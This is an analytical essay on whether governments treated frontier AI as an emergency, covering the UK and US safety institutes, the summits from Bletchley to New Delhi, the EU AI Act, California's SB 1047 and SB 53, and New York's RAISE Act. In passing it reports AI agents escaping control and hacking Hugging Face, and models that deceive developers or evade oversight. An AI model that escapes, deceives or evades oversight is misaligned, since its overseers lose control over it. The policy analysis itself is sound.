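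AISI's later work fits that statement. Its partnership with Google DeepMind covers alignment and monitoring chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In late November 2026, AISI sent the prime minister a letter, which the government published the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). By then AISI believed that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will work on more powerful systems.

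The American renaming went further, though observers disagreed about how far. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, described a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the same core mission under a new name. The centre's technical work partly supports MacKenzie, since it still tests whether AI systems can help with hacking and weapons. The national security taskforce also predates the 2025 renaming, so the Trump administration did not introduce the focus on national security.

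The centre's use of its tests has changed more. Its mandate now tells it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", which seems to leave little room for dangers nobody has yet observed. It must also compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for hidden backdoors in foreign models and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. In late 2024 the institute published results on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The assessments of individual models that NIST has listed in 2026 include three of Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The centre had stopped publishing its safety reports by August, when members of Congress began asking why. It still gives loss of control some attention, and has since issued advice on responding to incidents during training and evaluation.

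Both institutes pass the action-and-justification test, but their governments cite different threats. The United States now cites almost entirely threats to the nation. Britain cites both national security and the possibility that people will lose control of AI, and the second reason has become more prominent since its institute was renamed. British ministers had promised the Taskforce and its £100 million before most of the warnings, partly for commercial reasons, so the warnings probably affected its purpose more than whether it would exist.

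On 30 November 2026, the day the government published AISI's letter, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he wanted the G20 countries to reach an agreement on the issue in 2027.

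## Summit pledges from Bletchley to New Delhi

By the time Burnham called for a G20 agreement, governments had held four international summits on AI, at Bletchley Park (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Each ended with a declaration that is not legally binding. No single state can protect humanity from a technology that others are also building, so if the 2023 warnings led to emergency action, one would expect some of it to appear in agreements between states.

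### What would count as extraordinary between states?

The most basic rule between states is sovereignty. Each state decides what happens on its own territory and takes on only the obligations it accepts. An extraordinary measure would have to restrict that sovereignty, which a declaration of shared concern does not do. For example, states might accept a binding cap on the computing used to train any one model and let foreign inspectors check compliance. They might even give an international body power to act against a state's wishes, as the United States proposed for atomic energy in June 1946. Under its Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous atomic activity in the world, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator.

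Treaties are harder to classify. States join them by consent and through routine procedure, on subjects such as fishing quotas and double taxation, so a measure is not extraordinary just because it is binding. It still helps to ask the question behind Floyd's legal test, which is whether states would have accepted the limit if nobody had claimed a grave threat. They clearly would have accepted fishing quotas, but they would be very unlikely to let foreign officials into their most sensitive laboratories without such a claim.

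### Bletchley and Seoul

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the declaration at Bletchley, including the United States, China, India and Brazil. Russia did not take part, and New Zealand joined a year later. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) does not mention extinction, but it warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether people misuse them or fail to control them.

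The countries promised very little. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI, to develop their own risk-based policies, to support a network of scientific research and to meet again in 2024. They qualified their commitments five times with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", but they kept these limited promises. The next summit took place on schedule, several governments set up safety institutes, and Yoshua Bengio began work on a scientific report that British ministers had announced to Parliament.

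On the second day a smaller group discussed testing models for safety. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and the main Western AI companies, but not China. The same ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent on the science of AI safety in Seoul (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says the summits have had two tracks from the start, a large one that includes China and a small one for American allies.

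The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is more specific about danger than the Bletchley text. It describes models that could help terrorists and other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. Twenty-seven countries and the EU endorsed the statement. Brazil, China and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, are not among them. China chose not to sign, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), though it did not rule out taking part in later summits.

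The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. This is the closest the summits have come to setting a limit, but a proposal would still have had to be written, considered and agreed before it bound any state. The Paris declaration contained no agreed thresholds, and the companies that signed the separate Seoul commitments could choose their own.

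### Paris, New Delhi and after

France widened the agenda to include jobs, culture and public-interest AI, and kept safety as part of one of five workstreams. Krishnamurthy (2025) reported in *AI Action Summit* that India, China, the European Commission and more than 50 countries signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Britain objected that the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The signatories pledged to make AI sustainable and widely accessible, and planned an observatory to study its energy use. Krishnamurthy found that the discussion of risks had been sidelined.

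The EU's internal paperwork suggests that its governments thought little was at stake. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) describes the Paris statement as an "NBI", apparently short for non-binding instrument. Member states began considering it on 5 February and had all approved it in writing by the following evening.

The New Delhi declaration attracted far more support. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries when the declaration came out, and the list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since grown to 90, plus the EU and a United Nations agency that funds farming. The list includes the United States, China, Britain and Russia. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "harm", and the closest it comes to the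 concerns of Bletchley is a statement that understanding "potential security aspects" of AI remains important.

The New Delhi signatories mostly "take note of" initiatives, diplomatic language for acknowledging them without necessarily endorsing them. These include a charter on wider access to AI, a collection of successful uses and a playbook on training workers. Another initiative, the Trusted AI Commons, pools technical tools and benchmarks. Dawn reported criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public, and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

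Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists the summit's priorities as seizing the opportunities of AI and encouraging trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, Swissinfo reports. The United Nations' parallel forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva in July 2026 and drew people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Neither forum has announced plans for binding limits.

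Nobody has the job of checking whether countries do what they said at the previous summit. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo written just before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) thought the lack of formal structure was a strength at first, because governments could meet quickly and often. They also credited the summits with getting companies to take safety more seriously. But they wanted a small permanent secretariat, a continuing focus on the most advanced systems, and meetings between summits to track earlier commitments. Without these, the agenda depends on the host country, and the Seoul plan for thresholds could disappear without anyone having to explain why.

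### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report that Bengio leads has lasted better than any of the declarations. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before Paris, and the second in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi. The report has continued through three changes of host, a change of US administration and the removal of "safety" from the summits' name.

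About a hundred experts contribute to the International AI Safety Report, advised by a panel nominated by some 30 governments and by international organisations. They review the research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well the available safeguards work. People often compare the report with those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, while the AI experts have the final say over their own text. This makes the AI report more independent but also easier for a government to ignore, since its officials never had to agree to the wording.

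The report does not recommend policies or endorse the extinction warning. Its first full edition recorded that some experts consider loss of control implausible, others think it likely, and others see it as a modest probability that deserves attention because the consequences would be so severe. Bengio had signed both 2023 letters, but the report he chairs describes a disagreement. In the terms of securitization theory, the report does not make the threat claim but gives governments better grounds for accepting or rejecting it.

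A scientific assessment can support real limits when there is a treaty to use it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, requires countries to reassess its controls at least every four years using current scientific, technical and economic information. Countries tightened the original cuts several times as the evidence improved. There are no international controls on AI that countries could tighten in response to Bengio's report.

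### A treaty that did limit states

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a good comparison because its drafters also said they were protecting humanity. The preamble begins with the devastation that a nuclear war would bring upon "all mankind". The treaty opened for signature in 1968, after what *Post-War Efforts to Control the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* calls a decade-long debate. Its main purpose is to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to states without them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance.

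| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | AI summit declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | A treaty that binds the states that join it | Political statements |
| What states give up | Members without nuclear weapons may not make or acquire them | Nothing |
| Inspection | IAEA inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use | None |
| Response to a breach | The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions | No procedure |
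| Leaving | Three months' notice, with a statement of reasons | A state need only decline to sign the next text |
| Permanent body | The IAEA, which has its own staff and budget | None; each host organises its own summit |

The treaty meets a reasonable version of the rule-breaking test, because states gave up the right to a weapon that some of them could have built and let foreign officials inspect their nuclear plants. These terms were extraordinary, although states agreed to them through ordinary negotiation and ratification. The AI declarations are ordinary in both content and procedure.

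Still, the treaty has limits. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until 1991, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The five states that already had recognised arsenals kept them in return for a loose promise to negotiate disarmament. The two largest nuclear powers accepted numerical limits through separate agreements. The last of these, New START, expired on 5 February 2026 (Samuel, *Europe is too late to play the nuclear game*), eleven days before the New Delhi summit began.

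The comparison also covers unequal periods, since the treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima and only 27 months separate Bletchley from New Delhi. In 1948, three years after Hiroshima, states had agreed to no limits on nuclear weapons. The absence of an AI treaty so far is therefore weak evidence that there will never be one, though it is good evidence about what the 2023 warnings achieved in their first three years.

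### Sears on why states fail to protect humanity

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, tried to explain why states rarely take extraordinary action for humanity as a whole. The memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the abstract of his dissertation, which examines three attempts in detail: international control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. He also considered others more briefly, including the ozone layer, nuclear winter and climate change.

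Sears counted an attempt at macrosecuritization as a failure when somebody with a reasonable claim to authority presented a danger as an existential threat to humanity and proposed extraordinary action, but states did not respond strongly enough to remove or reduce the danger. Unlike the four tests applied so far, this demanding standard depends on results, so a government could break every rule it has and still fail if the danger remained.

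The biological weapons convention is an awkward case because it succeeded as an adopted measure but did much less to remove the danger. It bans a whole class of weapons, and Richard Nixon had already renounced America's biological weapons in 1969. But it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing.

In Sears's explanation, two accounts of security compete, one in which humanity needs protection from the technology and one in which the nation needs protection from its rivals. The great powers can agree on limits when they share the first account, but they prioritize their own power when the second prevails, because "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". Three conditions affect which account prevails: the stability of the distribution of power between states, the influence of each account's domestic advocates, and what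 political leaders themselves believe about the threat.

The atomic case fits well. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which summarises a 2026 journal article building on Sears, reports that Truman was only half persuaded and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, both countries had organised their defence around the bomb, and giving it up had become very hard. Lewis-Jones (2025) likewise argues in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* that the strategic thinking of rival powers has obscured the case for protecting humanity from nuclear war.

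Sears could not test his theory on the summits. He defended the dissertation in October 2022, according to Lecavalier (2023), and died the following March, a week before the pause letter. Later events mostly support him. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that America is ahead of China and will stay ahead. A president who sees AI this way has little reason to accept a limit on it. The same paper treats loss of control as a risk that the race creates, which is close to Sears's point that the two accounts work against each other.

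But rivalry cannot be the whole explanation. The ten countries in the smaller track are American allies and partners, and they accepted no binding limits even among themselves. They may have feared that restraint would help China, in which case rivalry would still explain their choice, but there are simpler possibilities. Rabitz argues that uncertainty about a new technology and states' unequal ability to develop it make strong agreements very difficult, even when everybody would gain from them. The problem eases as the technology matures, but by then societies have come to depend on it. This explanation fits AI at least as well as rivalry does, since a country with no frontier developer gives up little by accepting a ceiling, while the United States would give up a great deal.

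Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) are more pessimistic in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, arguing that no attempt to securitize nuclear weapons or climate change on behalf of humanity has succeeded, partly because policymakers "eternalize" such threats, or come to see them as permanent. On that view, even the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a failure, because it manages the danger of nuclear war without ending it. That judgment depends on whether the treaty was meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading or to save humanity from them.

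### Was Bletchley a departure?

On the day of the Bletchley Declaration, the UK government called it a "world-first agreement" and said that Britain had brought the leading AI nations together for the first time. The second claim is doubtful, because the G20, whose members include the United States, China and the EU, had endorsed a set of AI principles in 2019. The declaration's subject was new, however. Just two weeks after the United States tightened its controls on selling chips to China, the two rivals signed a warning that a commercial technology might cause catastrophic harm, possibly by escaping human control, even though no such catastrophe had yet happened.

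That counts in favour of securitization under the acceptance test, because any global measure on AI would need these governments' consent. But nothing in the Bletchley text suggests that they would have approved of breaking any rules. Its signatories recognised the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach that weighs benefits against risks. They accepted that the danger might be catastrophic but still favoured an ordinary response, which fits Corry's idea of riskification better than securitization.

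Each later summit strengthens the case that this was routine diplomacy. As the number of countries rose from 28 to 90, the warnings became weaker. The Bletchley text referred to "catastrophic" harm and the Seoul text to "severe risks", while the New Delhi text mentioned no such danger. This partly reflects the hosts' priorities, since India wanted poorer countries to share in the benefits of AI and had little reason to build its summit around frontier risks. But no other government made restoring the warning a condition of signing, though one would expect a government that believed humanity's survival was at stake to do so. Bletchley was a real departure in what rival states were willing to say together, but their only collective action was to pay for research, testing and further meetings.

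### Whose security?

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) question whether more securitization would have been better. They are responding to an article in which Sears proposed making the survival of humanity the basis of security policy. One of their objections is that somebody has to speak for humanity. States have often used violence in the name of humanity or civilisation, and have excluded some people from both. Hobson and Corry fear that powerful states would use the language of humanity's survival to pursue "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

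They also object to blurring Corry's distinction between threats and risks. An emergency response to a threat can end when the threat does. But the conditions that create a risk may never go away, so emergency powers against it could become permanent and spread to almost everything. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" of 2019, in which he considers worldwide surveillance as a way to stop anyone from using a technology that could destroy civilisation.

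Hobson and Corry do not show that these dangers are worse than the ones Sears wanted to prevent, and they leave open whether security language might lead to collective measures the world needs. They partly agree with Sears, who also thought national security thinking could make threats to humanity worse. They disagree about whether the language of security can be separated from the state. Sears thought its logic stayed the same when humanity took the place of the nation, while Hobson and Corry suspect the language would bring national habits with it, such as dividing the world into friends and enemies.

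The summit declarations have not tested this worry, because they gave nobody any power. It applies more to the limits that states did not adopt. The Non-Proliferation Treaty invokes all mankind but lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons. An international ceiling on training compute might have a similar effect. The companies with the best models are nearly all American or Chinese, and a ceiling at today's level could preserve their lead.

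## Laws on frontier AI in the European Union, California and New York

The summit declarations were not binding, but between 2024 and 2026 the European Union, California and New York adopted laws that bind the companies developing the largest models. Under Floyd's legal test, a new law is exceptional if only the threat makes it permissible. The records of drafts, votes and lobbying also make it easier to see whether legislators treated AI as an emergency.

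### Europe's rules for models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, mostly regulates uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, and its strictest duties apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk from the most capable models that could seriously affect the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25, falls between the two thresholds. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below its threshold, for example after a warning from a panel of scientists.

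A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code requires more on loss of control than most companies had committed to in their own policies. Most of the leading American developers signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it, so Meta must show compliance another way.

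The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that neither Britain's nor America's safety institute has. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses, but not those on general-purpose models.

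Most of the Act predates the warnings. The Commission proposed it in April 2021 without special rules for general-purpose models. National governments added such rules in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament added duties for foundation models in June 2023, and the systemic-risk class came only in the final negotiations in December 2023. Shortly before those negotiations ended, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding duties with codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral.

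The warnings probably helped to create the AI Act's class of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, quoted the extinction statement in her annual speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. The Act's preamble lists problems of human control and models that copy themselves as possible systemic risks, but it also lists disinformation and discrimination. ChatGPT's sudden popularity would have been a strong reason to regulate general-purpose models even without the warnings about extinction.

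### California's vetoed bill

The link to the warnings is closer in California, which had no bill on frontier models before 2023. State senator Scott Wiener published an outline in September 2023 and introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. One of the bill's official sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also describes SB 1047 in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of the bill that followed. SB 1047 would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed safeguards against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required independent audits, and created a state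 board to update the rules. Penalties would have depended on the cost of the computing. If a model that cost $100 million to train caused serious harm, its developer could have owed up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a later one.

The Legislature passed the bill after Wiener had weakened it, partly at Anthropic's request. Eight Californian members of Congress opposed it, and *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) calls their intervention in state politics unusual. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Like the British judges who ruled on detention in 2004, he accepted that there was a threat but rejected the measure. He agreed in his veto message that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he objected that the bill regulated models by their size, whether or not anyone used them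 in risky settings, and that it did not rest on enough evidence.

### SB 53 and its last-minute cuts

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Wiener introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, on 7 January 2025, and he expanded it in July after the group reported. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The signed text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) requires these developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All developers above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents within 15 days,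 or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The law does not set a minimum level of safety for models. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

In the summer of 2025, SB 53 was stricter than the version that became law. According to the committee's analysis, later amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and made the theft of a model's weights reportable only if it led to death or injury. At least one change broadened the bill by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe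 from 100 deaths to 50 deaths or serious injuries.

The committee wrote that these cuts were meant to address opponents' concerns. San Francisco Public Press (2026) reports that industry lobbyists had complained about the early drafts, but it could not find out who had requested which change. Wiener did not respond to the newspaper's request for records, and legislative officials declined to release them. Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill and then endorsed it. In its letter of support, Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise what it and many of its competitors already did.

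The amended text of SB 53 appeared around 5 September, the committee considered it on 11 September, and the Legislature passed it by the end of that week. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The hurried amendments mostly gave the bill's opponents what they wanted, so this was not the kind of haste that concerned Roe. The Legislature also did not pass SB 53 as an urgency statute, which the state constitution allows to take effect immediately if two-thirds of each house agree.

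### What New York's governor bargained away

Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes proposed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) quotes a memo in which Bores called AI "one of the most promising and dangerous technologies humans have ever developed". He wanted companies to have a safety plan, let outsiders review it, disclose major incidents and not dismiss employees who raised concerns.

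Legislators removed the outside review and the employee protections before the bill passed both houses on 12 June. Bores's office said existing labour law already covered most or all of the conduct addressed in the employee section.

New York governors can sign a bill on the condition that it is later changed through what are known as chapter amendments. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that in December Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing almost the entire bill with the wording of SB 53. She signed the original that month after legislators agreed to a compromise, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

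| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some smaller models trained to imitate them | Over 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Dangerous models | Developers may not release a model that they find creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban; developers must assess and report the risk |
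| Theft of model weights | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours, but only if it causes death or injury |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives reports | Attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that legislators kept the 72-hour deadline, where California allows 15 days, and made companies describe their safety measures in detail. The new office, which large developers will fund, can write further reporting rules. This meets part of Salter's criterion, because a government body gains a new power, though only to demand information.

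The bill attracted heavy lobbying. According to San Francisco Public Press, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others gave more than $100 million to a political group that opposed the bill. The group also campaigned against Bores when he ran for Congress. On the other side, Bores co-hosted an event with AI experts and engineers that raised nearly $250,000 for Hochul's re-election.

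Lobbying may not explain all of Governor Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act. Sources told Transformer that she went further than the state's own technology lobby had asked (*New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*). In her signing memo, she complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

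Hochul removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, the provision that came closest to treating AI as a threat to survival. The sponsors gave it up to save the rest, and the state senate approved the amendments by 58 votes to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The legislature had the amendments before it for two months, so they were not rushed either.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register by then. The new office hired its first full-time employee only in September 2026, when Governor Hochul said the state might also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). California's SB 1047 would have required something similar two years earlier. In November, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act.

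### An escape that nobody had to report

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Pho reports that California concluded the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The law covers loss of control only when it causes death or injury. It also covers models that deceive their developers in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk, but the state apparently did not think that provision applied. Wiener told Pho that vetoing the stronger bill had been a mistake.

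New York's final text copies California's definition of loss of control, so it would probably not have required a report of the escape. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 might well have required one, because it also covered models that acted without a user's request, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The bargaining therefore made the law less useful in practice within a year, since a regulator trying to prevent a catastrophe would most want to hear about an escape that harmed no people.

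California has since returned to independent audits, another idea that it had dropped. Newsom had signed bills relating to them by mid-September 2026, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Illinois has also adopted a frontier AI law similar to SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the California approach as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but want the state to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

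### How Europe regulates chlorine

The law also sorts chemical plants by size. The EU's Seveso Directive is named after an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976. It requires a site that holds 10 tonnes of chlorine to notify the authorities and have a written policy for preventing major accidents. At 25 tonnes, the operator must also submit a detailed safety report and prepare emergency plans, and inspectors normally visit at least once a year. If the safety measures are seriously deficient, the authorities must prohibit the site from operating.

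The AI Act resembles this fairly closely. It has a threshold, a duty to notify, a duty to assess and reduce risks, and an authority that can take a product off the market. The main difference is that it has no scheduled inspections.

The two American laws are much weaker than the European one. Neither provides for routine inspections, and neither lets an official reject a safety plan as inadequate or stop a release. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions to find violations. For a company with revenue of 10 billion, the maximum fine is 300 million in the European Union and 1 million per violation in California.

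These laws also fall far short of licensing, under which a company would need permission before it trained or released a model.

### Did the threat make the laws permissible?

The legislatures could pass all three laws under their ordinary powers, without claiming a mortal danger. The EU based the AI Act mainly on its power to harmonise the rules of the single market, which it also uses to regulate toys and medical devices, and the Act excludes national security from its scope. California put SB 53's main duties in its Business and Professions Code. American states routinely regulate dangerous businesses, and companies can challenge the rules in court. All three laws therefore fail the legal test for extraordinary measures. They also fail the rule-breaking test, because no government set aside a rule that bound it.

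SB 1047 would have failed too, even with its ban on unsafe releases. The ordinary rules for selling new medicines are stricter.

The laws do better on the action-and-justification test, although legislators usually cited dangers smaller than extinction. SB 53's findings mention "catastrophic risks" from hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but the statute does not mention extinction or humanity. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, a level that a train crash can reach. The committee's 29-page analysis cites the extinction statement in one sentence and adds that experts disagree considerably about how dangerous rogue AI is. The bill's supporters included labour unions and parents' organisations as well as groups concerned with human extinction.

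Still, the warnings seem to have led legislators to act earlier. Europe regulated chemical plants after Seveso, and Congress strengthened American drug law after thalidomide. California and New York wrote rules for AI catastrophes before one had happened, because experts said that it could be too late to act afterward. This fits Corry's idea of riskification. The warnings put frontier AI on the agendas of two state legislatures within about two years, and legislators then used ordinary bargaining to settle how strict the laws would be.

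### Washington's attempts to override the states

Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then failed to attach a moratorium to the annual defence bill, as Dayen reported in the *American Prospect* that December. The same month, Trump issued an executive order authorising federal lawsuits against states whose AI laws the administration considers a hindrance to innovation, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

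The order presents AI as a race with foreign adversaries, so here the language of national rivalry served to remove limits on AI. Trump turned to executive action after Congress had declined to act, which looks more like bypassing the legislature than anything the states did. But an order cannot repeal a state law. It can only direct government lawyers to challenge the law in court, where the state can defend it. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor a federal agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). That goes slightly too far, because an agency can override state law where Congress has authorized it to, though Congress does not seem to have done so for frontier AI. The main test case in late 2026 concerned Colorado, whose original AI law dealt with discrimination rather than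 catastrophes.

Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way to any federal law that does. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). California and New York had both dropped independent audits from their own bills. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. One safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

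Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. A bill that only blocks state laws now has little chance, given how House Democrats responded to a draft that offered audits in exchange. Federal safety duties have become more likely, perhaps combined with some limit on state laws, because companies want a single set of rules and will have to offer something in return. Any such bill will need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto.

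## The 2026 US order on government review of models before release

On 2 June 2026, while Congress was arguing over state laws, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets them. Sixteen months earlier he had revoked Biden's order, which required developers to report large models. Trump's order asks for more than Biden's in one way, because officials would use the models themselves instead of reading reports about them, but it doesn't require any company to take part. The review is harder to classify than the laws in Europe, California and New York, because security agencies run it and the government has refused to publish its rules.

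### What the order asks for

The three-page order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals mostly with protecting computer networks. Trump told agencies to strengthen the defences of military and civilian systems, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, and to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that would find software flaws and coordinate repairs, with voluntary help from AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

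Section 3 sets out the review, which applies to any "covered frontier model". The order gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose the score at which a model would be covered, rather than defining the term by size or cost. Biden, the European Union and the two states had all used the amount of computing as a rough guide to danger. A test of hacking skill can catch a small model that a computing threshold would miss. The disadvantage is that a company cannot know whether its model has passed a secret threshold until the government tells it, whereas it can add up its own computing.

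The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. The NSA is the country's signals intelligence agency, and CISA defends civilian networks. The three bodies consult the president's cyber and science advisers and the standards institute that houses the government's AI testing centre. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered.

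A developer first asks the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early to find and repair weaknesses in important systems. The 30-day period is measured back from the planned release to these partners, so the public may wait longer. Press accounts often describe it as the period before public release.

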